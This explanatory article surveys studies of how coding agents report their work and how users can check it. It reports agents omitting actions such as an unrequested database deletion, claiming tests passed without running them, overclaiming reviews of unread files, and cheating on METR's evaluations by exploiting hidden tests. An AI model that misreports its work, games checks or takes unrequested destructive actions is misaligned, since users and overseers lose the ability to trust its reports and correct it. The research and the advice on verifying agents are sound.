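The earlier login session has six actions: two file reads, one edit and three commands. The final report mentions two of them, the last test run ("The login test passes now") and the edit (the sentence about correcting session.py), so omission is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. One of the four missing actions deleted the database, but the measure gives it the same weight as a file read.

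Across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, average omission was 0.906, so reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions. The share is low partly because each claim could match only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. A report with four claims about 59 actions can cover at most 6.8% of them, even if one claim is "I updated all 30 files that used the old name". Any summary also has to leave out most file reads. Average omission doesn't measure how often reports left out something the user needed to know.

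Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, by type. They scored each list against the log from 0 to 1, combining how much of the log the model recovered with how much of its list was right. The average score was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. The model didn't have to name the files the agent read or the commands it ran, so a user trying to reconstruct the actual events would do worse.

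The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, so a user can't tell from a sparse report whether the session went badly.

### Reports that follow the plan

Agents often departed from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, they left an average of 27.7% of the planned work undone. This seems to have been mostly harmless, since developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when an agent had strayed further from its plan.

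Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated how much of each report matched the agent's plan, in order, and subtracted how much matched the log of its actions. Suppose an agent plans to edit a file and then run a script, but runs the script first. If its report puts the edit first, all of the report matches the plan and half matches the log, so the score is 0.5. The median score was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. But scores tended to be higher when the agent's actions departed further from the plan. The Spearman correlation between score and departure was 0.55, where 1 would mean that both rank the reports in the same order.

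Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. The score can be positive only if the agent departs from the plan, because when it carries out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove this effect. The drift is probably still real, because when agents departed furthest from the plan, most of their reports resembled the plan more than the log, which the definitions don't require. A report can drift in this sense without being false, as in the example of the script.

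The pattern gives someone who approved a plan and then typed `/focus` a reason to be careful. They expect the report to follow the plan, so when it does, they are less likely to ask whether the agent dropped a step.

### What the study can't tell us

The study doesn't give a reliable rate of false claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim that their rules couldn't settle, and then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The human coder agreed with the model on 55 of them. Cohen's kappa was only 0.185, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while the human accepted 36%.

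The automatic procedure marked 35.3% of all claims as unsupported. The researchers regard this as a lower bound because the model was lenient, but they draw no conclusions from it. The human coder's figure isn't a general rate either, because the 99 claims were deliberately chosen to include a mix of the model's verdicts and excluded any that the rules had settled.

Claude Code accounted for 82.9% of the sessions, so the results may not hold for other tools. The researchers also didn't compare focus mode with the normal view. Reports may be fuller in focus mode, where an instruction tells the model that the user sees only its final message.

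### What evidence each kind of claim needs

The reports contained 20,641 claims of three kinds, each of which needs different evidence. Roughly 63% were about actions, 32% about outcomes, and 5% about something the agent had not done.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "I pushed the changes" | The step in the log, with a result showing that it succeeded |
| Outcome | "All tests pass" | A check that would have failed if the claim were false, run after the last change |
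| Not having done something | "I didn't touch the settings" | No such step anywhere in the log, and a comparison showing that the settings are unchanged |

An action claim is usually the easiest to check, because a single step can settle it. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, an agent reported posting a review comment, and the log contained the command that posted it. Another agent reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the project. It had edited files and compared versions, but the log contained no push. A third reported creating a pull request (a proposed change for others to review), but it had only read some files and the results of some automatic checks.

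The agent reported "All tests pass" in a session where no tests had run. Every command in the relevant part of the log was a text search through the test files. The tests might have passed if run, but the agent had no evidence that they would.

Sometimes the agent does run a check, but the check doesn't establish the outcome it reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes several such cases. One agent ran a program that looks for errors in code, kept only the line of output showing that the program had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean". That line showed only that the program had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version. A third passed 225 tests and reported "Done",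 but had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project. To judge a reported outcome, a user needs to know which version the check covered, where it ran and under what conditions.

An agent's claim that it did not do something is hard to confirm from the log alone, because a command can change a file without naming it. In the login session, the `find` command could have deleted the database by matching a pattern, so searching the log for the database's name might find nothing. Comparing the files before and after the session is more reliable.

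Reports also contain explanations, such as that logins had expired after 60 seconds instead of an hour. An explanation needs a check that rules out other causes. The agent in the login session changed the time limit and deleted the database before it reran the test, so the passing test alone doesn't show which change fixed the problem. The time limit is much more likely to be the cause, since the test had failed because of an expired login. When the cause is less obvious, the user could ask the agent to undo one change and rerun the test.

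### How often agents misreport their work

In the largest study of real complaints, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues searched 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They found 16,118. In 22.58% of these, the agent had described its own work inaccurately, usually by claiming success too early. That percentage is a share of the complaints, not of all sessions.

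A developer asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item, and to confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. When the developer tried to use it, the program failed because a column was missing from the database. Trying the feature once was more informative than the agent's detailed report.

Tang and colleagues could count only the errors that developers noticed and mentioned, so the figure leaves out false reports that users believed, which are the main worry in focus mode. The share of episodes involving inaccurate reports grew over time, although complaints of all kinds became rarer. This may partly reflect a shift towards terminal agents, where inaccurate reports made up a larger share of complaints. The trend was not statistically significant within terminal sessions or editor sessions alone.

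More than a quarter of these sessions came from the SWE-chat collection, which Tang and colleagues date to January through April 2026. Most of the sessions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied therefore probably predate the /focus command.

Yang and colleagues checked reports against the logs in a random sample of SWE-chat sessions, one report per session, to find errors that nobody had complained about. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the log supported. A long report counted even if only one sentence was overstated, so this doesn't mean that 37% of the work was faulty. The sessions came from the same early adopters as in the other two studies, so this isn't independent confirmation.

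The same researchers classified 339 inaccurate claims that agents had admitted to after a user challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated what the work had achieved. Sorting out such a problem took a median of about six minutes of recorded agent time and three further messages from the user, but an error that nobody notices can have much worse consequences.

### Measurements of newer models

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested how agents describe work they haven't finished. The study gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit and two that involved documents rather than code (planning a software team's work and vetting mathematical proofs). Each model could take in all the files at once. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, which gave them an obvious chance to mention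 any files they had skipped.

In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, the final response was misleading, either because the agent claimed a complete review (52.8%) or because it didn't disclose the gap (27.5%). In the rest, the agent admitted that the review was partial.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. However, the researchers made thorough review difficult by design, because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behavior. Their rates are therefore a poor guide to a short bug fix, but more relevant when someone asks an agent to read 80 documents.

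Anthropic's own figures look much better. In one of its tests, a model summarizes a coding transcript with failures that a user would probably miss. Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's system card (a developer's published account of its tests on a model) that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi also concludes from that model's system card that its honesty improved, especially in agent work.

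Yet in the study by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 gave a misleading response in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. In Anthropic's test, the failures appear in the transcript, where the model can notice them. An unread file leaves no error message, so the agent has to compare what it did with everything it should have done. A low rate on Anthropic's test is therefore good evidence that a model will mention a failed command, but weaker evidence that it will mention work it skipped.

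The problem also occurs outside programming and document review. In *RUIBench* (2026), where agents controlled robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim that the task was complete. The agents usually made these false claims without looking at the scene again.

Nobody has established why agents overclaim. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that sound complete, because the system or person doing the grading can't always tell whether the agent did the work. They didn't test this, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier o3 model.

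Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build and modify other agents, compared final reports on some of these tasks with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial work or failure. The numbers are small, but it makes sense for a user to accept a report that says "I didn't finish the second part" and spend the time checking one that says "everything works".

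### Asking for a report that can be checked

Anthropic advises users to have Claude show evidence instead of asserting success, including the test output or the command it ran and what it returned. It points out that looking over such evidence is faster than repeating the check. A user can put a request like this at the end of the prompt:

When you finish, tell me:

1. which checks you ran after your last change, with the exact commands and the output that shows the result;
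2. what I asked for that you didn't do or didn't check;
3. what you did differently from the plan or beyond my request, including anything you deleted, installed or sent;
4. what you are least sure of, and how I could test it.

It is better to ask for a test result at the start than at the end, because the request can prompt the agent to run the test. A user who wants this in every session can put the request in the project's CLAUDE.md file, although the agent may not always follow it.

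The original report in the login session said only that the login test now passed and that the agent had corrected the time limit in session.py. With the request above, the agent might have written:

> I changed the login limit in session.py from 60 seconds to 3,600. After my last change I ran `pytest tests/test_login.py`, which printed "1 passed". I didn't run the project's other tests. Before rerunning the login test, I also deleted an old test database with a `find` command. You didn't ask for this, and I didn't keep a copy. I'm not sure whether other tests need that database, but running the full set would show this.

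This version still leaves out three of the six steps, but the user doesn't need to know about the two file reads or the first, failed test. It mentions the deletion, which the user might want to reverse, and the tests that the agent didn't run. It also gives the user a term, `pytest`, to search for in the transcript to check whether the command ran, whether it ran after the edit and whether its output matches the report.

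A user can start with the claim that their next decision depends on. If they are about to release the program, they can read the claim about the tests first and leave the exact number of edited lines for later. If the agent leaves out evidence it was asked for, such as a command and its output, and writes only "I verified that everything works", the user should treat the claim as unchecked.

Yang and colleagues recommend similar reports, which state the conditions of each check and what remains unverified. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether such reports improve people's decisions.

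### Why more text is not independent evidence

A user who doubts the report can ask the agent for a longer explanation, or whether it is sure. The answer may contain an admission or a detail to look up, but the same model writes it, often from the same mistaken belief about what it did. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested were already answering a question about the scope of their reviews when they claimed to have read files they had never opened.

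Quoted output has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The "1 passed" in a final report is text the model wrote, not the logged output. The model can copy from the wrong run or leave out a warning, as the agent did when it kept one line and reported "All clean". Displayed reasoning doesn't solve the problem either, because it may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

Errors can be common when an agent's own report is the only check on whether a job is finished. In one experiment in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), agents falsely reported completion in 21 of 56 runs under normal conditions and 37 of 56 when the system had faults.

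Giving the evidence to a fresh reader works better than asking the agent for another account. In *RUIBench*, a separate judge saw only the last images the agent had received. It recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false completion claims as false, and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model starting fresh, so the agent often had the evidence it needed and still reached the wrong conclusion.

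A user can do something similar by giving a second model the report and the saved transcript. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find any unfaithful claims in a report, it flagged 59.7% of those that human annotators had identified, and 78.8% of its flags were correct. A more detailed procedure, which checked each claim against the kinds of error the researchers had found earlier, raised these figures to 87.0% and 90.9%. They designed both the procedure and the annotations, so the procedure may work less well elsewhere, but even the simple request could point a user to a doubtful claim within minutes.

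This kind of review can only be as reliable as the transcript. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls in a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents expected a scoring system to read their transcripts, which makes the case very different from ordinary use. In everyday use, a reviewer can discover that the agent reported "All tests pass" without running the tests, but someone still has to run them to find out whether the claim is true.

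## Checking the finished work

Anthropic's main advice for getting better work from Claude is to give it a check it can run while it works. This can be a set of tests, a script that compares the output with a correct example, or a screenshot to compare with a design. The agent can then keep correcting its work until the check passes. Without a check, Anthropic explains, the agent stops when the work looks done, and the user has to notice every mistake.

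Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* calls giving the agent a way to check its work the most important practice in the guide, and promises that it will "markedly improve" the result. Anthropic's staff have claimed that it improves quality two- to threefold. Neither claim comes with a measurement, and the staff's figure is only an impression, with no explanation of what three times the quality would mean. The advice probably does help, because a failed test gives the agent information it wouldn't otherwise have.

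Users can choose how strictly a check controls when the agent stops. The easiest way is to ask the agent in the prompt to run the check. The `/goal` command sets a condition that a separate evaluator tests after every turn. A Stop hook is stricter, because it runs a script whenever the agent tries to finish and makes the agent keep working if the check fails. But Claude Code ends the turn after eight failures in a row, so a finished turn doesn't prove that the check passed.

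### Why the agent's own check isn't enough

The agent's own check helps it improve the work, while an independent check helps the user decide whether to accept it. One test can serve both purposes, but it is weaker evidence once the agent has worked to pass it, just as a teacher learns little about a student from an exam the student has already practiced on. A check is more independent if the agent didn't write it, couldn't change it and hadn't seen it.

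In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the estimate depended on how it treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

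| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The model's work was the same in all three rows, and someone who checked only whether it passed would have gotten the figure in the last row.

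METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so its results don't show how common cheating is in everyday work. In such work, an agent that can't fix a calculation might delete the failing test, or write code that returns the right answer only for the example in the test. A user can catch code like that by trying a different example.

### Work that passes the tests and still isn't wanted

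An agent can also pass a test honestly without producing something the user would accept. In a study from March, METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes by agents. The changes addressed real reported problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that judges solutions with automatic tests, and 265 of the changes had passed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

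The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for how strict the maintainers were, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They rejected some of the agents' changes for poor style, but others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. METR expects better prompting could fix many of the problems, so a rate of one half is probably too high for current agents. Whatever the current rate, the benchmark's tests still couldn't detect these faults.

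Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests from an open-source change can be too strict, because they were written to validate that change rather than every correct solution. This seems to have been rare in METR's study. Maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one of the problems.

### What running, testing and reading can find

The table lists five checks that don't require seeing the agent's steps, roughly from least to most effort. The order can change with the task. For example, having a model review a 2,000-line change takes much less effort than reading the diff.

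| Check | What it finds well | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use the product | Features that don't work or look wrong | Security holes and rare cases |
| Run tests the agent didn't write or alter | Damage to features that used to work | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Read the diff | Weakened tests and unrequested changes | Conflicts with code that didn't change |
| Have a separate model review the work | Many ordinary bugs | Faults that depend on knowledge of the project |
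| Have a person review the work | Wrong goals and code that will be hard to maintain | Some serious but subtle bugs |

Using the product takes minutes and requires no knowledge of code. The user can try the feature they asked for and then something slightly unusual, such as submitting an empty form or using a phone-sized screen. A developer writing on techtrenches.dev has the agent do this in a browser and query the database to confirm that the app saved the chat messages. But a program can work well for the person trying it and still be unsafe. In the same project, the agent had written code that let any user write into any chat by changing an identifier in the request. Someone testing the app with their own account would not have noticed the flaw, because the chat worked normally.

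Older tests show whether the agent broke something. The agent may have run only the test for the feature it changed, so the user should run the full set. If the agent edited any tests, the user can restore the versions from before the session and run those. Some may now fail because the user asked for different behavior, so the user can decide case by case whether a failure is a problem.

A quick way to check a test that the agent wrote is to run it on the old code. If a test for a bug fix passes there too, it doesn't detect the bug.

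The diff shows things that tests don't report, such as a deleted test or a change that nobody requested. It is less useful for finding faults in how the new code works with the rest of the program. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents CRBugBench, a collection of 1,000 bugs from the history of 98 open-source projects. Only 46.1% of these bugs were directly visible in the diff. In two large private projects at one company, the share was 22.8%. To find the rest, a reviewer needed to look at other files, know the project or run the program.

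### Review by another model

A fresh model can look at those other files. In CRBugBench, each reviewing agent received a change and the whole project but wasn't told there was a bug. The best model, Claude Opus 5, listed 71.9% of the bugs among its top five findings, for about $3 and ten minutes per change. Opus 4.6, from February, found 47.7%. Results were much worse on the private projects.

The benchmark can't show how models compare with people in general, because it contains only bugs that people eventually found. Human reviewers found about half of these before the change went in, and the rest were found later. Together, the original human reviews and Opus 5's reviews would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, so each found bugs that the other missed.

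The reviewing agents mostly read code, and ran it in only 8% of their turns. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in 56.2%. Sometimes they believed what the author had written about the change. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated its intended behavior. So it makes sense to give the reviewer the original request and the diff, but not the first agent's final report. This won't protect against misleading comments in the code.

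AI reviewers often find the file that contains a security flaw but misidentify the flaw. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 past changes that had introduced security flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a different problem in the right file.

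After a change to the program Wasmtime, one part of the code used a new numbering for its tables while another part still used the old one. A reviewer might warn that a number could be too large, and the agent might add a limit but leave the mismatch in place. Dealing with the reviewer's comments therefore doesn't guarantee that the flaw is gone. The study used changes from the projects' history, so it doesn't show how often agents write insecure code.

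Asking several models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to miss the same things. The eight models all missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. Given their individual scores, there would almost certainly have been no flaw that all eight missed if their errors had been independent. Some flaws are probably hard for any reviewer, but agreement between models is still weaker evidence than it seems, even when the models come from different companies.

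Adding models from different companies still helped in this study. The three best together found about nine in ten flaws, while the best alone found 78.1%. The results in CRBugBench were less encouraging:

| Reviews | Bugs found in the top five findings |
|---|---|
| One review by GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3% |
| Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, merged | 60.8% |
| Three reviews by different models, merged | 59.8% |

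The difference may come from how the studies combined the reviews. In the security study, a flaw counted as found if any model reported it, so a user would have to read every report to get the same benefit. In CRBugBench, an agent merged the reviews into one list and may have dropped some correct findings.

Neither study tested whether a model is worse at reviewing code that it wrote itself. The developer on techtrenches.dev used instances of the same model to write and review code, with mixed results. Over 17 pull requests, the agent's work needed 32 corrections after it had written the code. One reviewer caught the flaw that let users write into other people's chats. But two reviewers approved code that hid the copy button from visitors who weren't logged in, because such visitors shouldn't be able to change anything. The developer saw that copying text doesn't change anything on the server.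 The reviewers had checked that the code followed the rule, but not whether the rule made sense. According to the developer, none of the 32 faults reached the live product, but this is one person's account, with no comparison to other ways of working.

A reviewer also has to avoid false alarms, which neither CRBugBench nor the security study measured. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured both how many review comments were useful and how many known defects the reviewers found. Other models judged 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist to be useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the defects. So sensible comments don't show that a reviewer has found the important problems. The best systems in this study found about a third of the defects, but they ran on older or smaller models than the best in CRBugBench.

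*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often judged correct code to be wrong, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. In CRBugBench, however, asking for a more comprehensive review raised bug detection by up to 5.8 percentage points at about 10% higher cost. These results can both be true because CRBugBench doesn't penalize wrong findings, so a prompt that found more real bugs but also raised more false alarms would still score higher.

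Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. It suggests asking only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. A user can also ask the reviewer for an input that makes the program fail. Running that input settles many disputed findings in a few seconds.

### Review by people

CRBugBench found that people are better than models at judging whether code will be easy to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs. They also know what they wanted, which a model has to infer. Their time is therefore better spent checking the purpose and design of a change than searching every line for mistakes.

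Reading a model's review before checking the work may not help. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which such reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. Someone also has to check the model's comments. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid.

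Human review becomes harder to sustain as agents produce more code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

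| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a comment, both before and after. These silent approvals don't prove that reviewers were careless, since a good change may need no comment. But reviewers had about twice as many changes to handle, and most of the extra reviews were silent approvals.

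The company didn't undo a larger share of its changes, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that their measures miss outages, slowly worsening code and undiscovered defects. The company had also embraced AI more than most, with no limit on tool budgets, so other companies may not see the same growth. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review also tended to fall in public AI projects as signs of automation increased, although the gap between AI-written and other changes disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor.

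Focus mode makes it easier to run several agents at once because there is less to watch. Someone running several agents should ask what a colleague's approval involved before relying on it, and may need to start fewer sessions so that somebody has time to check the results.

### Checking a small code change

In the login session, the programmer checks the new one-hour limit by logging in, waiting two minutes (the old limit was one minute) and opening another page. The login still works, so the agent has fixed the original problem.

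The programmer then runs the full set of tests, and two unrelated to logins fail because they can't find their database. The failures reveal the deletion that the final report left out. The programmer rebuilds the database and both tests pass.

The diff shows one changed line and no edited tests. The change looks right, but the diff doesn't show what else uses the number. The programmer gives a fresh model the original request and the diff, and asks it to search the project for other uses. The model reports that the payment page uses the same limit to decide when to ask for the password again. Customers used to have to re-enter it after a minute, but with the change, anyone who sits down at a customer's computer within the hour can make a payment without the password.

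No existing test covers this, and the model can't determine whether the company would accept it. The colleague responsible for payments wants to keep the one-minute limit there. The programmer asks the agent to create a separate setting for payments and write a test for it. Before relying on the test, the programmer runs it on the agent's first version of the code, where it should fail.

### Checking a spreadsheet and its summary

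Similar checks work for office tasks. Suppose an agent combines 12 monthly sales files into one spreadsheet and writes a summary for the board. According to the summary, sales in the northern region grew 8%, from $500,000 to $540,000, because of a new store.

The user opens the spreadsheet and sees nothing odd. But the original files contain 4,812 rows in total, and the spreadsheet has only 4,401. The 411 missing rows match the length of the June file for the southern region, which the agent saved separately and left out. After the agent adds them, the user changes one sale to see whether the total changes too. If it doesn't, the agent typed in a number instead of a formula.

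Next, the user compares the total with a figure the agent never saw. The spreadsheet shows sales of $1.94 million, but the accounting system shows $1.90 million. A colleague in finance explains that the company records refunds in another file and that they came to $40,000, including $30,000 in the north. Last year's figure of $500,000 for the north already excludes refunds, so this year's comparable figure is $510,000 and growth there was 2%.

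A second model working from the same 12 files could have confirmed the 8%, because the refunds weren't in them. The files also contain no evidence that a new store caused the growth. The user can look at that store's sales separately or take the explanation out of the summary.

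## Choosing which steps to look at

Checking the finished work can reveal a fault without showing which step caused it, and some of an agent's choices aren't visible in the result at all. The steps contain this information, but a long session may have hundreds of them. Focus mode's one-line summary counts important and trivial steps alike. A more selective display could pick out the few steps that need a person's judgment.

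### What a display could pick out

| What to show | How software could find it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions the user didn't specify | A model compares the request with the steps | Most requests leave more open than anyone can review |
| Steps that can't be undone | Rules search the action log for commands that delete, send, publish or pay | A command's wording may not reveal its effect |
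| Departures from the plan | A model compares the plan with the action log | Most departures are harmless |
| Failed checks | The action log contains the errors and failed tests | Agents fail many checks on the way to a good result |
| Points where the agent was unsure | The agent flags them, or a model looks for guesses | An agent that is confidently wrong flags nothing |

Some of these need a further filter to be useful. A failed check needs attention if it never passed afterwards. In the earlier login session, the login test failed at the start and passed at the end, so that failure needs no attention. Developers whose agents strayed further from their plans were no more likely to correct the code, so a display that flagged every departure from the plan would mostly waste the user's time.

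Recent experiments have focused on decisions the user left unspecified and on changes to data. None of the four below tested a display built around irreversible steps, failed checks or the agent's uncertainty.

### Decisions the agent made by itself

In *Atlas* (2026), which looks at how researchers follow long agent runs, one researcher describes "forks in the road" where the agent picked one of several options as a matter of taste, without saying so. A choice like this can pass every check because it isn't wrong in itself.

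*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) distinguishes a result that fits the request from one that fits the user. In its example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that the children live in the state and finds the correct resident price, but some live elsewhere. A better agent could make the same mistake, because the teacher doesn't say where the children live.

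The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, tested whether showing people the choices an agent didn't make helps them. They recruited 48 people who knew some statistics but weren't experts. One question was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Reasonable analysts could adjust for different factors or use different statistical models, and their estimates of the effect ranged from negative to positive. Each participant considered two questions, giving an estimate before and after seeing any analysis. For one question they saw a single analysis with an extreme result, and for the other they saw three or nine analyses side by side.

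To measure how far people deferred to an extreme result, the study used this formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 2, sees a result of 10 and revises their estimate to 6 has given the result a weight of 0.5. This weight was 0.28 lower on average when participants saw several analyses. They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the review and reported more mental effort. At the $80 an hour used earlier, the extra time costs about $3, but the study didn't measure the cost of running the additional analyses.

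The study is good evidence that people rely too much on a single answer, but the effect probably won't be the same size in everyday use. The researchers deliberately chose extreme results for the single analysis, and a typical result would have misled people less. Experts wrote the alternatives, whereas an agent would have to think of them itself and could leave out the one that matters. The questions also had no agreed right answer, so the study measured deference rather than accuracy.

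When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative, so someone in focus mode is unlikely to think of the agent's other options unprompted. A user can get part of the benefit without special software by asking the agent which two or three of its choices would change the answer most, and having it rerun the work with the alternatives. Three analyses may be enough, because going from three to nine seemed to reduce deference only slightly further, and the difference was too uncertain to rely on. One participant picked the most agreeable answer, and the user has to resist doing the same.

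A display can show such decisions while the agent is still working. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a side panel built at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. A second model reads the agent's conversation, reasoning and unfinished work, then lists ideas to explore and choices that the user's prompt left open, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. The user can ask Sidecar questions, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work.

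Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web applications. A typical wait for the agent lasted a little over a minute. Participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and in 7 of 63 with it. Six participants said Sidecar helped them notice unwanted decisions before the agent finished, and one interrupted the run after such a warning.

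However, the median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a scale of 1 to 7. Participants opened 45 of the 112 suggestions, and some found that new ones arrived before they had dealt with the last. A designer without a programming background saw accurate notes about an algorithm, a kind of detail she wanted to leave to the agent. A useful display therefore has to choose what to show based on what the user is able and willing to decide, as well as on importance.

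Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether the finished videos and applications were better, so the study is more evidence about attention and involvement than about judgment. Sidecar also has people follow the agent as it works, while many people use focus mode to do something else. For them, a list of decisions at the end of the run would probably be more practical.

### Pausing the run or reviewing it afterwards

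In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) argue that a list at the end may come too late. They say people need to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, because errors that are obvious at one step can be hidden in the finished result.

PISTA, a tool that works inside Excel, pauses the agent at steps that change data or formulas and at steps where a decision affects later work. It combines the smaller operations behind each change into a single step. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user sees the formula and an explanation instead of 500 highlighted cells. The user can correct that step, and PISTA redoes the later steps that depend on it while keeping the original version.

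Sixteen people tried PISTA and an otherwise equivalent agent that made all its changes at once and summarized them. With PISTA, they explained more fully what the agent had done and wrote shorter prompts, about 13 words instead of 28. But they completed only slightly more of the work correctly, 53% instead of 50%. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the other agent, but PISTA itself had pointed out some of the problems they found.

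So participants understood the work better, but their results hardly improved. They also trusted PISTA more, and one participant felt less need to check thoroughly, which is worrying when the success rate is close to one half. The study doesn't report completion times, so it's unclear how much time the pauses took. Participants used fewer prompts with PISTA, but the size of the reduction is unclear because the study gives two different averages, 3.18 and 2.19, against 4.00 without it.

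The ordinary agent offered only a summary, so this experiment didn't test PISTA against a good tool for reviewing finished work. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a tool, Trace2Flow, which turns a completed session into a diagram. Each box is an operation, and the lines show where its data went. Clicking a box shows the operation's inputs and outputs.

Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether an agent had completed office tasks correctly. In some sessions they had the prompt, a progress checklist and the output, which is close to what focus mode shows. In others they also had the diagram. They judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions without the diagram (30%) and 15 of 23 with it (65%). How much it helped depended on the fault:

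| Fault | Recognized without the diagram | Recognized with it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the destinations of two groups of news articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out a separate list of nonfiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent saved old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

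The diagram helped most when a fault changed the diagram's shape. For example, a missing list of books appeared as a missing branch. The fictional place was a mistake about the content of one document, so the diagram looked the same as it would have for a real European city. Two of the faults were in the prompt itself, so the user could not have found them by comparing the result with the prompt alone and had to remember what the task was for.

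How people used the evidence also mattered. Participants who only looked at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One saw three CVs and three rows in the spreadsheet and assumed the agent had done the job. Participants who compared sources, for instance by checking the prompt against the output or rerunning one operation, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Participants chose their own methods, so the more careful people may have done better with any display.

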